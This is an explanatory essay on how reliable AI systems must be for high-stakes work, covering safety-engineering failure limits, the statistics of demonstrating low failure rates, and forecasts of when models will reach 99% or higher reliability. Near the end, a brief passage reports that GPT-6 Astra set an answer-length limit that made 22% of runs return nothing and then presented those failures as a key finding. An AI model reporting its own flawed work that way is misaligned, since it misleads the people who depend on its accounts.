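Ladkin (2015) points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that these numbers apply to whole safety functions, including hardware, not to software alone. A language model therefore couldn't meet SIL 3 by itself, although a safety function that included one might.

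In aviation, the limit depends on how much harm a failure would do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance from the US aviation regulator and not law, gives these approximate limits.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
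| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces it to a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. Dividing that target among an assumed 100 types of fatal failure gives a limit of one per billion hours for each.

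The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require a manufacturer to show that its system won't increase the risk to occupants and other road users compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant situation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules but left this comparison unchanged.

A standard like this requires a good estimate of how often people fail, and driving is one of the few tasks that has one. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, reports that US roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. Many crashes go unreported, so the true crash rate may be about twice as high. Human error causes more than 90% of crashes.

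### Converting between units

A success rate of 99.9% can mean very different levels of safety, depending on how often a system is used. An emergency shutdown system that faces one demand a year and fails on one in 1,000 will fail about once in 1,000 years. An AI agent that handles 20 tasks an hour and fails on one in 1,000 will fail about once every 50 hours, which is about 175,000 times as often.

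Rabanser and colleagues, who borrow ideas from safety engineering, suggest three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) for high-stakes autonomous work. At 20 tasks an hour, an agent with five nines would still fail once every 5,000 hours. That is 20 times too often for the weakest hourly limit in IEC 61508, which would allow the agent to fail on no more than one task in 2 million. But the standard counts only dangerous failures. If one failure in 100 were dangerous, the agent could fail on one task in 20,000 and still meet the limit.

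The conversion matters even more for fast systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered flight software that handles ten inputs a second and may fail in at most one ten-hour flight in a billion. The software processes 360,000 inputs per flight, so its failure rate per input must be below 10⁻⁹ ÷ 360,000, or about three in a quadrillion.

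Driving risk is usually measured by distance. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the US death rate comes to about one per 3.7 million hours. This figure still isn't directly comparable with the aviation targets, because it counts road deaths from all causes, while the aviation targets count failures of aircraft systems.

### How harm and checking change the threshold

A simple calculation shows how the threshold depends on harm and on checking. Suppose a company will accept an average loss of €0.10 per task from failures. Then

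highest acceptable failure rate = €0.10 ÷ (cost of one failure × share of failures that get past the check).

| Cost of one failure | Nobody checks the output | A reviewer catches 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| €10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| €1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

In this example, the reviewer changes the required reliability by one nine, while the difference between a cheap failure and a very expensive one changes it by five. The calculation leaves out the cost of the review. It also assumes that one loss of €1 million is no worse than 100,000 losses of €10, an assumption that a small company or a regulator may not accept.

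The reviewer helps only if they see the output before it takes effect, and they may not always catch 90% of failures. If a manufacturer relies on the crew to notice and respond to a failure, the FAA expects it to verify that this will work. The FAA also classes a failure as hazardous if it would overload the crew so much that they couldn't be relied on to do their tasks properly. A reviewer could be similarly overloaded if an AI agent produces work faster than they can read it.

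### The rule of three

Once a company has chosen a threshold, it needs evidence that its system meets it. Suppose the system fails with probability q on each independent trial. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, the 95% upper bound on q is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

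q ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without failure for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

These are minimum figures. If one trial fails, testers need about 4,700 trials in total, not 3,000, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If two fail, they need about 6,300.

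A system that meets the threshold can also easily fail the test. One that fails on average once in 2,000 trials has half the failure rate the threshold allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. At one failure in 10,000 trials, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants a 95% chance of demonstrating three nines needs a system with almost five nines, or about one failure in 58,000 trials.

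### Tests that would take centuries

Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, this would take about 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Safer cars would have to drive even further because deaths would be rarer. Injuries and crashes are common enough that a few million miles without one would suffice.

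Aviation limits are far harder to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first few bugs. If this trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. The last would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

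Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. At $0.10 per attempt, 3 million attempts would cost $300,000. But someone also has to check each result. If each check takes a person five minutes, checking them all would take 250,000 hours, well over a century of full-time work. Using a program to check them would be much cheaper, but the test could then be no more reliable than the program.

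Aircraft manufacturers don't rely on testing alone. The FAA accepts that it may be impossible to test every state of a complex system, and lets manufacturers use strict design and verification procedures to reduce errors. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. If two independent parts each fail in one hour out of 100,000, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours on average.

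This calculation works only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish independence by experiment for separately written programs at such low failure rates. For language models, the assumption is often false, since different models share many of their mistakes.

Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The two positions are compatible, because Butler and Finelli's objection applies mainly to failure rates below one in 10 million hours. Ordinary testing can show three nines (99.9% success) per task, as long as the trials are independent.

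### Why 100 tasks run 30 times are not 3,000 trials

The quickest way to get 3,000 results is to take a benchmark of 100 tasks and run each one 30 times. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of the tasks its users give it and always succeeds on the rest. A random sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of including no tasks that the agent fails. All 3,000 runs would then succeed, and the rule of three would seem to show a failure rate below 0.1% when the true rate is 1%. With 3,000 different tasks, the chance of including none that the agent fails would be less than one in a trillion.

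The formula for effectively independent votes among several models also gives a rough answer here. With 30 runs per task, the number of effectively independent trials is

3,000 ÷ (1 + 29ρ),

where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. If ρ is 0, all 3,000 runs count, and if ρ is 1, only 100 do. At a ρ of 0.5, the runs are worth about 190 independent trials, which can rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%. On the desktop tasks in OSWorld, the share was even higher, at 60% to 72%.

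Repeating tasks makes more sense if the system will only do those 100 tasks. Even then, 30 successes on one task show only that the failure rate on that task is below about 10%.

Ladkin lists further conditions for a valid test. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in later use, and each trial must start from the same initial state. An agent that remembers earlier conversations may break the second condition. Testers must also rule out hidden influences. In one of Ladkin's examples, a developer was sure that a program didn't depend on satellite navigation signals, but the program stopped working properly soon after assessors switched on a jammer.

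In another example, a particular combination of inputs puts software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. If that combination never came up in testing, even a very long record of success would not reveal the failure. Language models accept almost any text as input, so testers have even less chance of covering every combination that matters.

### Predicting rare failures from smaller tests

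A pass-or-fail test discards information, because a model that passes may have had a one-in-a-million chance of failing or a one-in-ten chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these chances to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. It mainly examines whether Anthropic's Claude models would give harmful information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances.

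For each test query, they first estimated p, the probability that the model would produce the harmful output. They then converted it into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p, the probability of failure on a query, but spreads out the very small probabilities. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, plotting each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high. Extending this line gives, for example, the score that only one query in 100,000 would reach, and converting that score back gives p for that query.

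Under this method, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor, which is two-thirds in the invented example below.

| Number of queries | Chance of harmful output on the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

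Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried for this kind of forecast, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

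Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test, the researchers estimated p by sampling many answers to each query and checking for a telltale word. The forecasts were then right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. Sampling takes far more computation, because finding a one-in-10,000 chance of failure on a single query requires tens of thousands of answers.

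The method depends on assumptions about the tail of the distribution, the rare queries with the highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of events such as record floods, shows that under fairly general conditions such tails take one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, which produces the straight line. They also assume that the ten highest scores in the test already lie in the tail. With only ten points, a few unusual queries can change the line's slope.

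Their forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. But attackers can change their approach once they learn what works, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. A separate kind of failure that never appears in the test, like the maintenance mode in Ladkin's example, would not affect the ten highest scores. The study extrapolated by at most about a thousandfold, but widely used models can receive billions of queries. The method is therefore more useful for warning a developer that a failure is likely than for proving that one is not.

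A model can also be unsafe when no single query is especially risky. If each query has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output in 500,000 queries is more than 99%.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these calculations assume that testers can recognise a failure, but wrong labels in a benchmark can hide one. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed "platinum" benchmarks, carefully revised to remove errors and ambiguity. Leading models at the time still failed on some of these questions, and showed previously unknown patterns of failure in which they consistently got certain types of problem wrong.

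Suppose 1% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong. A perfect model will then score 99%, and it will have almost no chance of getting through 3,000 questions without a recorded failure. If a model's true failure rate falls tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, its recorded failure rate will fall only from about 1.1% to 1.01%.

A score above 99% on this benchmark would be a warning sign, because a model could reach it only by matching some of the wrong answers in its answer key, perhaps because it had seen them in training.

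Checking every recorded failure by hand would find correct answers that the answer key had rejected, but testers also need to check a sample of the passes to find wrong answers that it had accepted. If the marking misses half of all real failures, 3,000 recorded successes can show only that the failure rate is below one in 500, not one in 1,000.

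## Forecasting when a reliability threshold will be reached

Anyone who sets a failure limit for a job will also want to know when AI will meet it. A common argument is that this will happen well after models reach a high average score on the same kind of work. It rests on three premises:

- Average performance follows a trend that forecasters can extend.
- High-stakes work requires a failure rate far below the one that comes with a high score.
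- Failure rates fall gradually, not all at once.

If these assumptions are true, a model that scores 90% on a set of tasks will need more time to reach 99.9%. The stricter target comes later even if reliability improves as fast as average performance.

### How well the premises hold

METR's time horizons are good evidence of a steady trend in average performance, but the trend's future speed is uncertain. METR (2026) puts the long-run doubling time of the 50% horizon at 196 days, which it describes as seven months. Since 2024 the doubling time has been about half as long. The blog post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, attributes much of this speed-up to a rapid increase in the computing used for reinforcement learning. It predicts that the trend will return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer increase that computing so quickly. In November 2026, Kinniment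 and colleagues still described the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly.

Only some work needs a very low failure rate. A reader's comment on *METR Time Horizons* lists three cases: when users can't easily check the result, when failure has serious consequences, and when the attempt is expensive, such as moving a large ship. Much software work can tolerate more failures, because tests catch many errors and backups can undo them. A success rate of 80% may be enough for that work. If so, the delay in reaching the required reliability is short.

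The premise that failures decline gradually is the least certain, because different kinds of failure become rarer at different rates. *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on 26 coding tasks. The failure rate on single attempts fell from 47% to 29%, as one kind of mid-run breakdown almost disappeared. But Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports no improvement between the same two versions in how often their code was secure.

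A success rate rising from a low base also provides little information about how fast rare failures will disappear. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of freelance projects AI could complete to a paying client's standard rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. Successes became about six times as common, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 84.2%.

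### A forecast for a fixed set of tasks

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time and failures halve every six months. The time needed to reach a target is

months = 6 × log₂(starting failure rate ÷ target failure rate).

If the failure rate halves every six months, a tenfold reduction takes 3.32 halvings, or about 20 months. Going from 90% to 99.9% success means cutting failures a hundredfold, which takes about 40 months. Each further nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes another 20 months.

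Some failures may never shrink, however capable models become. Some tasks may lack necessary information, for example, or successive models may keep making the same mistake. If such permanent failures affect a share f of attempts, and only the rest halve every six months, the failure rate after t months is

f + (10% − f) × 2^(−t/6).

| Permanent failures | Months to reach 99% | Months to reach 99.9% |
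|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 |
| 0.05% of attempts | 20 | 46 |
| 0.09% of attempts | 21 | 60 |
| 0.5% of attempts | 25 | Never |

A floor of 0.09% on the failure rate hardly affects the date for reaching 99% reliability, but it delays 99.9% by 20 months. The floor would also be very hard to detect in time. After 20 months, the failure rate would be 1.07% with the floor and 0.99% without it, and testers would need about 60,000 independent trials to get a margin of error as small as that difference.

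### A forecast in task lengths

A forecaster can also ask when the 99% horizon will reach the length that the 50% horizon has today. If both horizons double at the same steady pace, the delay is

delay = log₂(50% horizon ÷ 99% horizon) × doubling time.

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons. The table applies this formula to the three curves for METR's data, using a slope of 0.86 for the logistic curve and a κ of 0.7 for the Weibull curve. The faster doubling time, 3.6 months, is midway between METR's estimate for models released since 2023 and its estimate for models released since 2024.

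| Curve | Doublings from 50% to 99% | Delay if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Logistic | 7.7 | 28 months | 54 months |
| Weibull | 8.7 | 31 months | 61 months |

At 99.9%, the delays at the faster pace are 34, 42 and 49 months.

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. At the faster pace, the leading models' 99% horizon would reach that length between June 2027 and March 2028, depending on the curve. At the slower pace, it would do so between March 2029 and September 2030.

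METR's 80% horizons allow a rough check of the method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026, so the delay between reaching an hour at 50% and at 80% reliability was at most 12 months. If the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon, the formula predicts a delay of seven to nine months at the faster pace. The prediction is reasonably close, given that METR changed its tasks in between and another model may have reached an 80% horizon of an hour sooner.

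The task-length forecast also implies how quickly failures decline on fixed tasks. On the logistic curve, each doubling of the horizon divides the odds of failure on a given task by 2^0.86, or 1.8. Once failures are rare, the failure rate therefore halves about every 4.2 months at the faster pace and every 8.1 months at the slower one. The fixed-task forecast assumes six months, which is between these figures.

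### When reliability improves more slowly

On this logistic curve, the 50% horizon is 207 times the 99% horizon. If that ratio stays constant, reliability improves exactly as fast as average performance, but the 99% horizon reaches any given task length 28 months after the 50% horizon does.

The 99% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon only if the ratio between them grows. In 36 months at the faster pace, the 50% horizon would double ten times. If the ratio grew from 207 to 828 over the same period, the 99% horizon would double only eight times, or once every 4.5 months. The delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the 99% horizon reaching it would grow from 28 to 35 months.

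METR's data show no clear change in the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, which supports a fixed delay more than a growing one. But nobody has measured how the corresponding ratio for the 99% horizon has changed.

Even with a constant ratio, the delay depends on how long the extra doublings will take. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months for one more year and every seven months after that, the logistic delay becomes about three and a half years.

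### Reliability levels in published forecasts

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were later. For their forecast, they extrapolated the 80% horizon, and a commenter on tdo's post interpreted their accelerating curve as predicting a four-hour horizon by the end of 2025.

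Whether that prediction came true depends on the reliability level. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, which makes the prediction look accurate. But the 80% horizon was 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 1 hour 10 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach four hours around August 2026, about eight months later than predicted.

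In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that overall progress on the numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

The same group, the AI Futures Project, also forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. It defines this as AI that a leading AI company would keep using for programming even if doing so meant laying off all its human software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one and cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four. These and other changes moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

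At four months per doubling, cutting the required task length to a third brings the date forward by about six months. Changing the required reliability can matter much more. On the logistic curve, requiring 99% success instead of 80% would delay the date by about 22 months, and accepting 50% would bring it forward by about nine months.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were unsure whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. Neither sets a reliability level, although time spent fixing AI's mistakes would reduce the measured speed-up.

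In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A company could make that choice even if its AI often failed, as long as the AI produced better research overall. The forecast therefore doesn't imply 99.9% or 99.999% reliability.

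Cotra's forecasts use the 50% horizon. In January 2026, Cotra predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but raised the forecast to over 100 hours in March, after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6. On the three curves, a 50% horizon of 100 hours corresponds to a 99% horizon of 14 to 90 minutes. Opus 4.6 already showed a large gap of this kind. Of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

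Cotra also suggests that very long tasks may not be much harder than moderately long ones, because people can divide them into parts. Agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks might then make steady progress on projects of any size, though Cotra doubts this would fully work. Dividing projects this way would also require high reliability on each part. A 2,000-hour project has 25 parts of 80 hours each. If each part has an 80% chance of success and nobody corrects the failures, the whole project has a 0.4% chance of success. At 99% per part, the chance is 78%.

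### Top scores and a job standard

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marks the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met 100% of the requirements, so it would have rejected or revised all of this work.

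The November round included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, although these two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

Some benchmark scores are far closer to perfect. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. A model can therefore score 99.9% on one benchmark and still miss a third of the requirements in ordinary office work.

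A model can also meet 65% of the requirements while completing far fewer than 65% of the tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each independently 65% of the time, it will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. It would have to meet each requirement 93% of the time to complete half of such tasks, and 99.9% of the time to complete 99% of them.

The unmet requirements may also be the harder ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

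Epoch has already removed the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Staff now partly automate this step. The model's success rate is far below 99.9%, but a person can see a bad chart and ask for another. This supports the view that easily checked work can be automated before models are highly reliable.

### Reasons to expect shorter delays

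Faster progress shortens any delay that consists of a fixed number of doublings. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects progress to become two to three times faster if AI automates AI research, even without further acceleration. If this cut the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.2–1.8 months, the logistic delay would fall from 28 months to 9–14 months. But Davidson warns that a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit progress.

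The 99% horizon may also grow unusually fast at first. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is between two and ten minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks in this range are hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones, so a small improvement in ability might make the 99% horizon several times longer.

Checking and voting can help a system reach a reliability threshold years earlier. Sampling answers until one leads by three votes can cut scattered failures from 10% to 0.14%. If failures otherwise halve every six months, the same reduction would take about 37 months.

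Some jobs may require only that AI fail no more often than people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* tracks the human-relative horizon, which compares AI with METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. An accelerating curve fitted to these results implied that AI would match people at every task length by September 2026.

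The result depends on a weak human baseline. According to METR's curve, its testers would complete only 22% of 16-hour tasks. If people could complete 80%, the projected date would move to April 2027. Extrapolating the slopes of the success curves instead gives a date around 2029, but those slopes are doubtful because METR later corrected an error that had made its curves too shallow. An agent that only matched the testers would also fail most 16-hour tasks, so it wouldn't be dependable on them. Matching human reliability is a more useful standard in fields such as driving, where people's failure rate is well known and society already accepts it.

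### Reasons to expect longer delays

Repeated mistakes could create a floor like the one in the fixed-task forecast. Tan and colleagues found that, on short factual questions, these mistakes hardly decline as models grow. A second model used as a checker may make the same mistakes.

AI needs more doublings to reach the same threshold on less familiar work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. If the horizon for a job is a tenth as long as for METR's tasks, AI needs 3.3 more doublings, which take 12 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one.

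Naam estimated that the horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work. At the faster pace, that gap adds about 18 months to the delay between 80% and 99% reliability. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay for this kind of work will grow.

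Progress may be slower on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Proving that a system meets its threshold takes further time. By the rule of three, demonstrating 99.9% success requires about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. An agent that handles 20 cases a day would need 150 days to complete them. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so at that pace the developer would have released two newer versions by the time testing ended, and the results would not automatically apply to them. Testers might also have to wait months or years to learn whether each decision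 was right, such as whether to approve a loan or give a medical treatment.

A system would need a failure rate of about one in 58,000 to have a 95% chance of passing this test. If failures halve every six months, the rate would take another 35 months to fall from one in 1,000 to that level. Allowing a few failures would shorten the wait, but the test would need more trials.

### The record of self-driving cars

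Self-driving cars show how long it can take to get from a successful demonstration to dependable use. In 2007, six vehicles completed a 60-mile course in mock city traffic in the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, opened the first public service without human drivers 13 years later, in October 2020, and it covered only a small area in metropolitan Phoenix, Arizona.

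This precedent is a poor basis for estimating the delay for AI agents. Cars also needed better sensors, permission from regulators and a workable business, so falling failure rates explain only part of the 13 years. Companies can test thousands of copies of an AI agent at once and can often undo its mistakes. The comparison is closer for AI that controls machinery or makes medical decisions, where testing is slower and failures can kill. The Phoenix service suggests that dependable use may begin in narrow, familiar conditions long before it becomes general.

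Forecasts about such technologies can take many years to settle. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, mentions a 2010 bet with a friend about the future of self-driving cars that came due in March 2026.

### What a forecaster should report

A forecast of when AI will be dependable should name the tasks, the required success rate and the conditions of use. It should state whether the success rate applies to one attempt or to repeated attempts, and whether it includes the effect of voting, automatic checks or a human reviewer. Readers also need the current failure rate with its margin of error, the assumed rate of improvement and the share of failures the forecaster expects to remain.

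Task-length forecasts are also uncertain because it is hard to measure how long tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in these times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This would move the forecast date for a task of a given length by about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one, but would not change the delay between the 50% and 99% horizons.

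The forecaster should also give separate dates for when a system will probably meet the threshold and when testers could have enough evidence to show it. Using the example of GPT-5's 50% horizon, a complete forecast might read as follows:

*On software tasks like METR's that take people about 2 hours 17 minutes, the best agent working without outside checks will succeed on 99% of single attempts between June 2027 and March 2028 if horizons double every 3.6 months, or between March 2029 and September 2030 if they double every seven months. This assumes that the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons stays constant and that no failures are permanent. Showing it with 95% confidence will require at least 300 different tasks of this length without a failure.*

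METR's enlarged set has only 228 tasks of all lengths, so testers would have to create many new ones before they could confirm such a forecast.
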